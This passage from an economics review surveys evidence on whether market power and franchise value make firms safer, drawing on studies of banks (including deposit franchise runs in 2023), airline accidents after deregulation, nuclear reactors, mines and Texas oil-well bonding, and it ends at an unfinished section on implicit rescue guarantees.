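These comparisons have two weaknesses. Profits raise both the Lerner index and the Z-score, so the two can rise together even if banks don't change their behavior. Beck and colleagues checked for this and found that profits also varied less when market power was higher, which the overlap between the two measures wouldn't explain. A well-run bank may also have a high Lerner index because its costs are low, and be safe for the same reason, even if it faces as many rivals as any other bank.

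The study helps explain why competition seems to do serious harm in one country and little in another, but not why some studies find that competition makes banks safer.

### When a high franchise value goes with more risk

Gianni De Nicolò, who with Boyd developed the argument about borrowers, returned to Keeley's question using data on US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023. In *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, De Nicolò (2025) found that banks with a higher Tobin's q later had less capital and were closer to insolvency. Keeley had found the opposite for 1970 to 1986. De Nicolò concludes that the data reject the franchise-value hypothesis.

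De Nicolò accepts that a bank with more to lose has an incentive to be careful. The no-gambling condition shows this incentive when only the bank's future profits change. In a real market, whatever raises those profits is likely to change other things too, and those changes together can outweigh the incentive.

One of those things is operating cost, which De Nicolò found was higher at banks with higher rents. Suppose protection from rivals raises a bank's income by $10 million a year, and its managers let costs rise by $8 million. The owners have only $2 million a year more to protect, and the bank has a much larger payroll to meet in a bad year. Regulated airlines also lost most of their potential rents to higher costs.

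An earlier version of the work, *Bank Risk and Bank Rents* (DeNicolo' and Zotova, 2022), covered 1,136 listed banks in 25 advanced economies from 1985 to 2017. It found that a higher q predicted more risk once q was above about 1, where investors value a bank at more than its recorded assets. When DeNicolo' and Zotova put realistic numbers into two standard models of a bank, the hypothesis held only if rents were implausibly high. In their model of a whole industry that banks could enter and leave, weaker competition made banks riskier in the long run.

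The main doubt about this evidence is whether q measures how much a bank has to lose. As Gan pointed out, deposit insurance can give even a reckless bank a high q, and De Nicolò's own results confirm that government guarantees raise q. A high q may therefore mean that a bank has a lot to lose or that its owners expect someone else to cover its losses. Keeley's study, which reached the opposite conclusion, has the same problem.

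### Safer loans at banks with loyal depositors

Li and Song (2023), in *Deposit Market Power and Bank Risk-Taking*, avoided q by looking at one source of rent, a bank's ability to keep its deposit rates low when the Federal Reserve raises interest rates. They estimated each bank's beta, which is how much its interest costs rise when the Fed's rate goes up by one percentage point. A lower beta means more power over depositors. The average among 3,437 American banks was 0.34 points.

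The study measured risk by comparing a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets. To calculate those assets, regulators count a business loan in full, a soundly made mortgage at half its value and some government-guaranteed loans at zero. Between 1996 and 2020, banks with a beta 0.1 lower had about 7 percent fewer risk-weighted assets for each dollar of capital. In the Great Recession, loan losses were 0.83 percent of assets at the third of banks with the most power over depositors and 1.33 percent at the third with the least.

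Banks with loyal depositors might simply operate in places where borrowers are safer. To check this, Li and Song compared banks that operated in only one county with others in the same county, and the pattern remained. They also looked at the years after 2009, when the Fed's rate was near zero and every bank paid depositors almost nothing, so power over depositors was worth little. The difference in risk between the two kinds of bank became much smaller, as expected if deposit profits were making banks careful. But many banks became more cautious after the financial crisis, which could also have narrowed the difference.

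Li and Song's results and De Nicolò's can both be correct. A bank earns deposit rents only as long as it stays open and keeps its depositors, so it has a clear reason to avoid failure. Tobin's q combines these rents with other sources of value, some of which reward risk. However, Li and Song studied only credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay, and several banks with very profitable deposits failed in 2023 for a different reason.

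### How a valuable franchise can cause a run

In the year before March 2023, the Fed raised short-term interest rates by nearly 5 percentage points, and long-term rates rose by about 2.5. Banks' $17 trillion of long-term loans and securities lost value because they paid the old, lower rates. *Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2023, updated August 2025) estimates the loss at about $1.7 trillion, compared with bank capital of $2.2 trillion.

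Investors stayed calm because deposits had become much more profitable. Banks typically passed on about 40 percent of an interest rate increase to depositors, so a 5-point increase let them keep 3 points, or $510 billion a year on $17 trillion of deposits. The researchers estimate that the value of these future profits rose from about zero in 2021 to 11 percent of banks' assets just before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023.

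A bank earns those profits only if its depositors stay. Suppose two banks each owe depositors $90 and had loans and securities worth $100. Higher interest rates have cut the value of those assets to $92 at Bank A and $85 at Bank B.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities | $92 | $85 |
| Franchise value from insured deposits | $6 | $1 |
| Franchise value from uninsured deposits | $5 | $11 |
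| Total if all depositors stay | $103 | $97 |
| Total if uninsured depositors leave | $98 | $86 |
| Owed to depositors | $90 | $90 |

Both banks can pay everyone if their depositors stay. If the uninsured depositors leave, Bank A is still solvent but Bank B is not. Each uninsured depositor at Bank B therefore has a reason to leave if the others might. A run can happen even if Bank B can sell all its loans and securities at once for their full market value, because the depositors destroy the franchise by leaving.

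In a deposit franchise run, a bank fails because it loses its future profits, whereas the usual argument treats that loss as a consequence of failure.

Silicon Valley Bank resembled Bank B. Almost all its deposits were in uninsured business accounts that paid very little interest. Drechsler and colleagues find that it stood out in this respect, along with Signature Bank and First Republic, which also failed. Citigroup had many uninsured deposits too, but it paid close to the market rate on them, so it had little franchise value to lose if those depositors left.

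By Li and Song's measure, Silicon Valley Bank's low deposit rates would have been a sign of market power, which usually goes with safer loans. But banks with such market power also tend to buy more long-term securities, whose steady income helps cover their costs if interest rates fall and deposits become less profitable. These securities also lose more value when rates rise, so a bank can lend carefully and still be vulnerable to a run.

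Economists disagree about how many banks were in danger. Drechsler and colleagues estimated that fewer than 1 percent were, while another team estimated that a third would have been at risk of a run if regulators had not intervened. The estimates differ mainly because Drechsler and colleagues give much more weight to the value of insured deposits, which depositors have little reason to withdraw.

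Researchers also disagree about whether higher interest rates make a bank's franchise more valuable. Suppose a bank keeps $100 of deposits forever and earns 60 percent of the market interest rate on them. At a rate of 2 percent, it earns $1.20 a year, which is worth $1.20 / 0.02 = $60 today. At 5 percent, it earns $3 a year, but future earnings are discounted more heavily, so the value is still $3 / 0.05 = $60.

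The franchise gains value only because the bank's costs don't rise with interest rates. If running the branches costs $1 a year, a rise in rates reduces the present value of that cost from $50 to $20, and the franchise's value rises from $10 to $40. DeMarzo, Krishnamurthy and Nagel (2024) reply in *Interest Rate Risk in Banking* that banks also earn a fixed margin on their loans, which loses value when rates rise. If that margin is $1.50 a year, its present value falls from $75 to $30, and the value of the whole franchise falls from $85 to $70.

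If DeMarzo and colleagues are right, higher rates leave banks with less franchise value to protect. That would weaken Duque Gabriel and colleagues' explanation of why banks become more cautious after rate increases. DeMarzo and colleagues still find that most American banks had enough franchise value left in 2024 to remain solvent.

Drechsler and colleagues conclude that a bank can't safely rely on its deposit franchise in place of capital. A bank could avoid a run by holding only short-term assets, but it might then become insolvent if interest rates fell and its deposit profits shrank. To be safe from both a run and falling rates, it needs enough capital to survive the loss of its uninsured deposit franchise. It needs more capital if it pays uninsured depositors less interest.

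## Whether profitable airlines are safer

Most bank studies measure whether the bank survives. Airline accidents also hurt customers, and American authorities have counted them for decades. Economists have used these counts to study whether flying became more dangerous after Congress let airlines compete in 1978, and whether an airline has more accidents after an unprofitable year.

### Accidents before and after 1978

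Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991), a review of the research, gives little support to critics of deregulation, who warned that competition would force airlines to skimp on maintenance and training. Large US airlines had 54 percent fewer accidents per million departures in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

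But flying had long been getting safer, as jets replaced propeller planes and navigation improved. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, estimated that accidents per departure fell by 6.4 percent a year between 1955 and 1986. At that pace they would fall by about 47 percent in ten years, so most of the 54 percent drop would probably have happened anyway. Rose also projected the 1955–77 trend forward and found that later accident rates stayed close to it. They were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990.

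*Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) follows the record to 1996. Accidents per departure stopped falling around 1980, and by the 1990s they were well above what the 1960–78 trend predicted. Deaths per passenger-mile stayed on their earlier trend until five very deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996. The two measures differ partly because the average trip grew from 825 to 990 miles. Most crashes happen near takeoff or landing, so a longer trip spreads the same risk over more miles.

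Savage doubts that deregulation caused the plateau in airline safety. The big improvements of the 1960s and 1970s came from jets and better air traffic control, and nothing comparable followed. Boeing 727s and DC-9s still made up much of the fleet in 1996, but Savage thinks airlines would have kept them even under regulation, because they were well designed and fuel had become cheaper. If so, judging deregulation against the earlier trend sets too high a standard, because that trend included the one-time gain from replacing propeller planes with jets.

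The causes of accidents are also evidence against the critics' view. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85, more than accidents in general, so they made up a smaller share of the total. That share should have grown if airlines had skimped on maintenance. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between overhauls after deregulation, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down.

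The safety record kept improving after Savage's data ended. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety*, which defends deregulation, counts one fatal accident involving a US airline in a six-year period, the 2009 crash of a commuter plane near Buffalo.

### New airlines and commuter airlines

Deregulation let inexperienced airlines into the market. In the early 1980s their overall accident rates were no worse than those of established airlines, and in one study they were about half as high. But a passenger's risk of dying was much higher on the new jet airlines, at 1 in 870,000 flights compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. Only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, however, and each had one. The new airlines carried so few passengers that one crash more or less would have changed the comparison.

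Newer airlines seem to have been less safe than established ones. Savage found that new jet airlines had 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures between 1991 and 1995, compared with 5.05 at established jet airlines. An incident is a hazardous event that doesn't end in death, serious injury or major damage. New airlines usually have little franchise value to protect, but they also lack experience. Rose found that airlines that had flown more miles had fewer fatal accidents, so inexperience may explain some of the difference.

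In many small towns, commuter airlines with small planes replaced jets. Between 1979 and 1985, 1.27 of every million passengers who boarded a commuter plane died, compared with 0.38 on the largest jet airlines. This comparison overstates the added risk in those towns, because the commuter airlines that replaced jets were mostly large ones, which had better safety records, and they made fewer stops. After adjusting for both, Rose reports 0.87 deaths per million trips on the commuter planes and 0.60 on the jets they replaced.

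In 1978 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened the rules on commuter airlines' maintenance, pilots and equipment. The airlines' passenger death rate fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85, even as commuter flying grew. Savage attributes most of the improvement to larger turboprop planes, which the airlines bought because they had more passengers to carry.

Savage estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths a year through new airlines, financial pressure and the switch to commuter planes. Deregulation also prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year, because more people flew instead of driving. These figures are rough, but they show that competition can make travel safer even if it makes some airlines more dangerous.

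### Accidents after a poor year

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to compare airlines' profits with their later accidents. The measure of profit was the operating margin:

operating margin = 1 − operating expenses / operating revenue.

An airline that takes in $100 million and spends $93 million on its operations has a margin of 7 percent. Rose estimated how an airline's accidents in one year depended on its margin the year before, with the formula

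expected accidents = departures × e^(−0.969 × margin + other factors).

The other factors include the year, the length of flights, the airline's experience and where it flew. Adjusting for them is essential. Airlines based in Alaska, for example, had about three and a half times as many accidents per departure as similar airlines elsewhere, regardless of their profits.

An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The average airline in the sample had 1.35 accidents a year, so with the higher margin it would have had about one fewer accident every ten years. The improvement is only slightly larger than one year's decline in accidents under the long-run trend.

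Most of these accidents killed nobody. The average airline had a fatal accident about once every six years. Rose estimates that each additional 5 percentage points of margin is associated with more than 15 percent fewer fatal accidents. This is a larger effect than for accidents overall, but the estimate is less precise.

Some airlines might have good managers who both earn money and prevent accidents. To test this, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. If lasting differences in management explained the link between profits and safety, it should have disappeared, but it became stronger. The test can't rule out that a change of management affected both profits and safety.

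Rose also divided the airlines by size. The percentages below follow from Rose's estimates when each airline is compared with its own average.

| Average departures a year | Airlines | Accidents after a margin 5 points higher | Incidents after a margin 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | 3% fewer (could be chance) | 4% more |

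The accident data are too sparse to establish that size matters. The incident data, which cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986, show a clear difference between the groups, but they depend on what airlines choose to report. A careful airline may report more hazards than a careless one. Rose thinks selective reporting is more likely to hide the link between profit and safety than to create it, because an airline in financial trouble has a reason to report fewer hazards.

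Rose suggests that profits might matter less at the largest airlines, such as American and United, because they can borrow more easily and the FAA may watch them more closely. They also fly so often that outsiders can learn more from their accident records.

Rose's 1987 paper found no sign that accidents across the whole industry rose after unprofitable years. If anything, they fell slightly, though the estimate was very uncertain. This doesn't contradict the later result, because the industry test had fewer than thirty yearly observations and an industry average gives most weight to the largest airlines, where the link was weakest.

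### Why the studies disagree

Researchers before Rose had found no clear link between profits and safety. Golbe (1986) studied eleven large American airlines in the 1960s and found that the more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Rose points out that the sample was small and included only large airlines, where profits seem to matter least.

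Accidents are so rare that even a real effect is hard to detect. At 3.4 accidents per million departures, an airline with 75,000 departures a year has an accident about once every four years. If one of two equal sets of flights truly had 7.4 percent fewer accidents, each set would need about 1,350 accidents before the difference was twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance. Rose's whole sample had about 980. Rose could still detect an effect because many airlines' margins differed by much more than 7.6 points, but the main estimate was just short of twice its standard error.

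Accidents also reduce profits, so Rose used profits from the year before. This works less well if an airline is careless for years, since the previous year's accidents could have reduced that year's profits. But Rose found that an airline with unexpectedly many accidents one year had only slightly more than expected the next.

The delay between cutting maintenance and having accidents could also hide the effect of low profits. An airline that cuts maintenance saves money immediately but may not crash until years later, so for a while it looks both profitable and safe. If the accidents start while its profits are still high, profitable airlines will appear more dangerous.

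Savage also questions Rose's study because three-quarters of the data come from before deregulation, when richer airlines may have been quicker to buy the new, safer jets. If so, the link might not apply to airlines that all fly similar planes. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, partly answer this with data from 1980 to 2002. Profitable airlines again had fewer accidents. The result was statistically significant at the 10 percent level for 18 regional airlines, but not for 12 major ones.

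Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, studied 120 Canadian airlines between 1976 and 1987. According to Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, they found that smaller airlines with higher operating margins had more accidents, while those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. Among the large airlines, margins made no clear difference. Cutting maintenance raises an airline's margin, which may explain why the more profitable small airlines had more accidents.

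Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, thinks earlier researchers disagreed because they looked for a straight-line relationship between profit and safety. He studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They had 915 accidents, some as minor as a baggage cart hitting a plane. According to the university, the risk was highest when an airline's profits were close to its target. For every 10 percent that profits were above or below the target, an accident was 7 percent less likely. Incident data showed the same pattern.

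Madsen suggests that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realizing it. An airline just short of its profit target might reach it by postponing some maintenance, while one far below would miss it anyway. If this is right, a study of airlines mostly below their targets would find that higher profits go with more accidents, and a study of airlines above their targets would find the opposite. Neither franchise value nor a shortage of cash would produce this pattern, because either would make the least profitable airlines the most dangerous.

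### Fuel prices and concentration

*Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) covers 1,628 accidents and serious incidents at US airlines from 1990 to 2014, or about five a month. It uses jet fuel prices to help separate cause from effect, because a rise in fuel prices puts pressure on every airline's profits, and an accident at one airline can't cause such a rise. Fuel accounted for 20 to 30 percent of airlines' operating costs.

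When fuel prices rose by 10 percent, accidents and serious incidents were 8 to 9 percent higher three months later. Stamolampros found no clear effect in the month of the rise or the next two, so the result depends heavily on the delay. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market were also associated with more accidents, and these results depended less on timing.

Stamolampros then looked at whether managers or stressed employees were responsible. After fuel prices rose, inspectors found more violations of workplace safety rules at airlines, but employees' online reviews of their employers didn't become significantly worse. Stamolampros concludes that managers were probably cutting corners. But the violations concern the safety of workers, and an airline could neglect that while still taking care of its planes.

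Unlike the studies of profits, the study also measured concentration, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every airline's market share. Ten airlines with 10 percent each would give 10 × 10² = 1,000, close to the average in the data. In the main estimate, a 1 percent rise in the index was associated with nearly 3 percent fewer accidents. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, though it was clearer in some other versions of the estimate.

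This is modest evidence that accidents are less common when a few airlines have more of the market, but it isn't evidence about market power. The estimate relies on monthly changes in a national index, while fares depend largely on how many airlines fly a particular route. Small monthly changes are also unlikely to alter the profits airlines expect over the coming years.

### Profitable airlines and protected airlines

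None of these studies shows that market power makes airlines safer. They measure profitability, and an airline with many rivals can still have a high operating margin because its costs are low or the economy is booming.

Profits might make airlines safer by giving them money to spend on safety or by giving them more to lose from an accident. Rose's results fit the first explanation at least as well as the second. The strongest results compare an airline's good years with its bad years. A bad year immediately reduces an airline's cash but may hardly change its prospects. Before 1978, a bad year could even improve those prospects, because the Civil Aeronautics Board gave lucrative routes to airlines in financial trouble. The link between profits and safety was also strongest at smaller airlines, which probably found it harder to borrow.

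Other evidence is less consistent with a shortage of cash as the explanation. If cash were the main problem, airlines with more working capital (money and other short-term assets, minus short-term debts) should have had fewer incidents. Rose found this at medium-sized airlines, but small airlines with more working capital had more incidents, and Rose couldn't explain why.

Dionne and colleagues found some support for the idea that owners with nothing to lose take more risk. Smaller airlines that owed more than they owned had worse safety records than solvent ones. Among the solvent ones, those with more debt had fewer accidents. Limited liability could explain why the insolvent airlines did worse, but they were probably also short of cash, which could explain it too.

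None of these studies can separate the two explanations, because none examined an event that changed an airline's future profits but not its current income, such as news that a strong rival would arrive in a few years.

### What an airline loses in a crash

Rose describes a study of 62 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985 with passengers aboard. The airline's market value fell by an average of 1.5 percent, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars, over two days. Another study found a fall of 2.3 percent after crashes that involved pilot error. Higher insurance premiums explained between a third and a half of that fall.

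These losses are small compared with those in the no-gambling condition, in which a firm that fails loses all its future profits. In the earlier example, a firm's future profits are worth 90. If a crash would cost it 2 percent of that, or 1.8, then a 5 percent chance of a crash costs it 0.09 on average, and it would take that chance to save more than 0.09. It may lose much more if the government steps in, as it did with ValuJet, which had to stop flying after a crash in 1996 exposed poor maintenance.

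A crash has little lasting effect on demand for the airline. Before deregulation it had almost no effect at all. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost about 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. Passengers may have reacted more because they had more airlines to choose from, as supporters of competition would expect. But the estimate for the period after deregulation comes from only 13 crashes and is barely distinguishable from zero. In Taiwan, a crash also reduced demand for other airlines by about 5 percent, so some passengers stopped flying instead of switching.

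### What passengers can't see

Savage argues that passengers may recognize a notoriously dangerous airline but can't rank the ordinary ones. Crashes are too rare to show which airlines are careful, and airlines hardly ever advertise their safety. An airline would therefore struggle to charge more for extra precautions, but it could quietly cut precautions and keep charging the normal fare, perhaps for years.

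Even then, an airline has some reason to prevent crashes, because they destroy its planes and expose it to claims. In Savage's model, the airline's expected safety cost for each flight is

cost of precautions + chance of a crash × cost of a crash to the airline.

Suppose a crash would cost an airline $200 million, and a precaution reduces the chance of a crash by one in ten million per flight. The precaution saves the airline an average of $20 a flight. It is worth buying at $15 a flight, even if passengers never notice it and the airline earns only a normal profit. The airline would buy it at $30 a flight only if passengers would pay more or a regulator required it.

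Safety rules probably weaken the link between profits and accidents, because they prevent even airlines that earn little from cutting some precautions. The link could be stronger in an industry with looser rules. The rules have this effect only if airlines expect them to be enforced. The number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and the agency admitted that it had not done most routine inspections.

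Accidents didn't rise during those years. Savage thinks the country may have been lucky, and notes that safety can outlast the spending that created it. An airline close to bankruptcy may still have well-trained pilots and well-kept planes from more profitable years. In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, 10 percent of pilots said airlines frequently pressured them to fly planes with more broken equipment than the rules allowed, and another 40 percent said it happened sometimes. Pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say maintenance had got worse. The union had its own reasons to criticize deregulation, but pilots can notice neglected maintenance long before it causes a crash.

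## Profits and accidents in nuclear power, mining and drilling

In other hazardous industries, economists have found events that help separate the effects of cash from those of future profits, which the airline studies couldn't do. Some of these events also changed how much a firm earns from each extra unit of output.

### Workplaces whose owners got more cash

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government records of injuries at about 25,000 American workplaces to the accounts of the companies that owned them. Following the same workplaces between 2002 and 2009, they found more injuries after the owner took on more debt. When debt rose by 22 percentage points of company assets (one standard deviation), the injury rate was 5.6 percent higher the next year. At average injury rates, that is about one extra injury a year for every 430 workers.

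More debt leaves a company with less cash and its owners with less to lose, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a one-time tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- Credit markets froze in August 2007, so companies with a lot of debt due in 2008 struggled to replace it with new loans.
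- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, before falling back. Oil companies could spend the extra income at their workplaces outside the oil business.

Injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. The tax holiday reduced the injury rate at affected workplaces by about 2 percent, and the credit freeze raised it by about 3 percent. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a larger change in annual cash flow, equal to about 15 percent of a company's assets, would change injuries by 8 to 12 percent.

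The tax holiday provides more convincing evidence than the other two events. Before it, injury rates at affected and unaffected workplaces had moved almost in parallel, which wasn't true before the credit freeze. The oil comparison includes only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 companies.

A one-off tax windfall has little effect on a company's future profits, so this result suggests that having money to spend matters in its own right. Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate, very roughly, that each injury costs a company about $99,000 in higher wages, lost output and other expenses. If so, some companies short of cash may have skipped precautions that would have paid for themselves.

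A plant can be short of money even if its owner isn't. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed BP's decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

### Mines that earned more per tonne

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that mines are less safe when metal prices are high. If cash were all that mattered, high prices would make them safer. The study compared the world prices of 16 metals, including gold, copper and uranium, with quarterly injury reports from American mines between 1983 and 2015. No single mine can influence these prices, so they change a mine's income for reasons unrelated to its safety.

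When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10 percent, the mine had about 1.5 percent more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. Government inspectors also found about 1.3 percent more safety violations during routine inspections, including some they blamed on serious negligence by the mine's operator.

Mines hire more people when prices rise, and new workers have more accidents. But injuries also increased among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months. Serious injuries increased too, so the rise isn't only due to workers being more willing to report minor ones.

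Charles and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing precautions that take money from those that take time. A mine needs money to replace worn equipment, but it needs time to train workers or stop for maintenance. A high metal price provides the money and makes the time more expensive, because the mine gives up more profit for every hour it isn't digging. It can also make it worthwhile to dig in unstable ground. In their model,

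change in accidents = increase from faster production + increase from less training − decrease from better equipment.

To isolate the effect of cash, the study looked at companies that owned mines producing different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a higher silver price gives it more money to spend on the gold mine without making an hour of gold mining more valuable. When the price of the metals from a company's other mines rose by 10 percent, a mine's injury rate fell by about 0.2 percent. Cash therefore seems to improve safety in mining too. Its effect may be larger, because the company may pass only part of the extra income on to the mine.

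A rise in the price of a mine's own metal also increased injuries less if the mine had no sister mines. A 10 percent rise increased injuries by about 0.7 percent at these mines and by 1.6 percent at mines that belonged to a larger group, but the difference was only marginally significant. Mines on their own are probably shorter of cash, so they may have spent more of the extra income on safety.

Making a mine safer can greatly reduce its output. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, examines coal mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state gave their operators reason to expect accidents to become more expensive. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates fell by 18 to 80 percent, while productivity fell by 11 percent. The researchers estimate that the lost productivity cost about two and a half times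 what the safety improvements were worth.

The metal-price results don't necessarily contradict the franchise-value hypothesis. If a mine operator expects high prices to end soon, those prices raise what it can earn by taking risks now but barely change its future profits, so the no-gambling condition also predicts more risk-taking. And because an ordinary injury rarely closes a mine, even an operator that expects high prices to last may not think that taking risks endangers its future profits.

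### Reactors that earned more per hour

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned America's nuclear plants and charged prices meant to cover their costs. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

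*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the reactors that were sold with those that regulated utilities kept, before and after the sales. The sold reactors, which operated in competitive markets, had fewer fires and fewer malfunctions that caused an unplanned change in power. Regulators took fewer serious enforcement actions against them, and their workers received less radiation. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

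The reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman cites an estimate by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that generation rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Hausman argues that the new owners had the same reason to improve both output and safety, even though running reactors more might be expected to cause more accidents. A reactor costs much less to run than the coal and gas plants it competes with, so it earns a large margin whenever it is on.

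Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatt-hours every hour, and its owner spends $15 to produce each one and sells it for $40. The owner earns $25,000 an hour, or $600,000 a day. If a malfunction shuts the reactor for 30 days, an owner who sells at market prices loses $18 million on top of the cost of repairs. A regulated utility that can recover its costs from customers loses much less, so it has less reason to prevent the malfunction.

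A high margin therefore seems to have had opposite effects in reactors and mines. A likely reason is that reactors usually run at full power, so their owners can't earn much more by rushing, and a safety problem can stop production for weeks. In a mine, most injuries don't stop production for long, but many precautions do. In either industry, a precaution pays for itself if

margin × (output saved − output given up) + other accident costs avoided ≥ cost of the precaution.

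A higher profit margin makes it more worthwhile to shut a reactor for a one-day inspection that prevents an average of three days of outages, but less worthwhile to stop work at a mine for a day of training if the mine would have lost only an hour of output to the injuries prevented.

A high margin could still tempt a reactor's owner to postpone an inspection or keep running with a fault that seems unlikely to cause an outage. Hausman warns that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants. Owners may also skip repairs at a plant that is about to close permanently, because they have no future profits there to protect.

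The study can't show directly whether a catastrophe became less likely. Hausman assumes that fires and malfunctions rise and fall with that risk. This may not be true, because minor malfunctions cost the owner money, but limited liability means that the public would bear much of the cost of a disaster.

Even the improvement in minor malfunctions is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) published a reply in the same journal. The evidence that competition did no measurable harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made reactors safer.

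### Oil producers with little to lose

An oil or gas well can contaminate groundwater, and someone has to plug it when production ends. A small producer may be judgment-proof, with too few assets to cover these costs, and leave them to others by going bankrupt. According to Boomhower's online appendix, 60 percent of Texas's roughly 8,200 oil and gas producers took in less than about $251,000 a year between 1996 and 2002, in 2010 dollars, and a fifth took in less than $27,000.

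A 2001 Texas law made it harder for producers to avoid paying for environmental damage. It required each of them to post a bond, which works as insurance against damage the firm can't pay for. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price on the firm's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A financially weak firm with a poor record therefore had to pay more to stay in business.

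Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule to study what happens when firms can no longer escape these costs so easily. It took effect as producers renewed their annual licenses between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when the rule would apply to them. Many of the smallest left the industry that year, while the largest were hardly affected:

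| Size of producer | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year it took effect | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Output from the smallest 80 percent of producers fell by about 5 percent when the rule began to apply to them. License renewals in other years had no measurable effect on their output. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production that small firms gave up.

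After the rule, the number of wells that firms leaving the industry abandoned without cleaning up fell from about 16 a month to about three, and the rate of rule violations fell by about 23 percent. The American Economic Association reports that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but didn't change meaningfully among large ones. This difference makes an industry-wide cause, such as a change in the oil price, a less likely explanation for the improvement.

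The improvement came partly from better practices and partly from the departure of the small drillers with the worst records. Insurers had a reason to charge careless firms more, which is the condition under which Shavell expected compulsory insurance to work. Production also became concentrated in larger firms, but that gave them no real power over the price of oil. Concentration and safety can therefore increase together without market power being the cause.

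### Steady profit and a high margin on extra output

In nuclear power, mining and drilling, firms with more spare cash and more assets to lose are generally safer, but a high margin on each extra unit of output can reduce safety. A firm's total profit doesn't show how much it would gain by producing a little more.

Suppose two mines each earn $10 million a year and expect to keep earning it, so they have the same franchise value. The first supplies a fixed amount of ore under a long contract and has slack in its schedule, so a day of safety training costs it $5,000 for trainers and no lost sales. The second can sell every extra tonne at a high price, so it loses $60,000 in profit on top of the same $5,000. If the training would prevent injuries that cost either mine $20,000, only the first mine has a financial reason to provide it.

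Market power can produce the first kind of profit. Suppose a monopolist sells 100 units at $10 each and takes in $1,000. To sell one more, it would have to cut the price of every unit to $9.90, and it would take in only $999.90. It has no reason to rush to produce the extra unit, even if making it costs nothing. A small firm in a competitive market could sell one more unit at the full $10.

This is a reason to expect some protected firms to be more careful, but the evidence from mines, oil wells and reactors doesn't test it. The mines and oil producers had almost no influence over their prices, and the reactors that Hausman studied had just lost their protection from competition.

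## What happens when a rescue is expected

Large firms with few rivals often have the most rent to protect, but they may also be the firms a government is least willing to let fail. An implicit guarantee is a widely held expectation that the government will rescue a "too big to fail" firm, even though it has made no legal promise to do so. If owners expect a rescue to let them keep the firm, they also expect to keep its rents, so they have less reason to be careful.

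The firm in the earlier examples, which earns 10 a year, refuses a gamble that adds 4 to this year's profit but brings a 5 percent chance of ruin. Suppose another firm is four times as large and has enough market power to earn 60 a year, so its future profits are worth 540. The same kind of gamble would add 16 to this year's profit but cost it an average of 27 in future profits. The larger firm should therefore be much harder to tempt than the small one.

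But if the large firm has a 50 percent chance of a rescue that leaves its owners in place, its average loss falls to 13.5 and it takes the gamble. The small firm, which nobody would rescue, still refuses it. The large firm's extra rents keep it careful only if the chance of such a rescue is below about 41 percent.

### Rescuing lenders and rescuing owners

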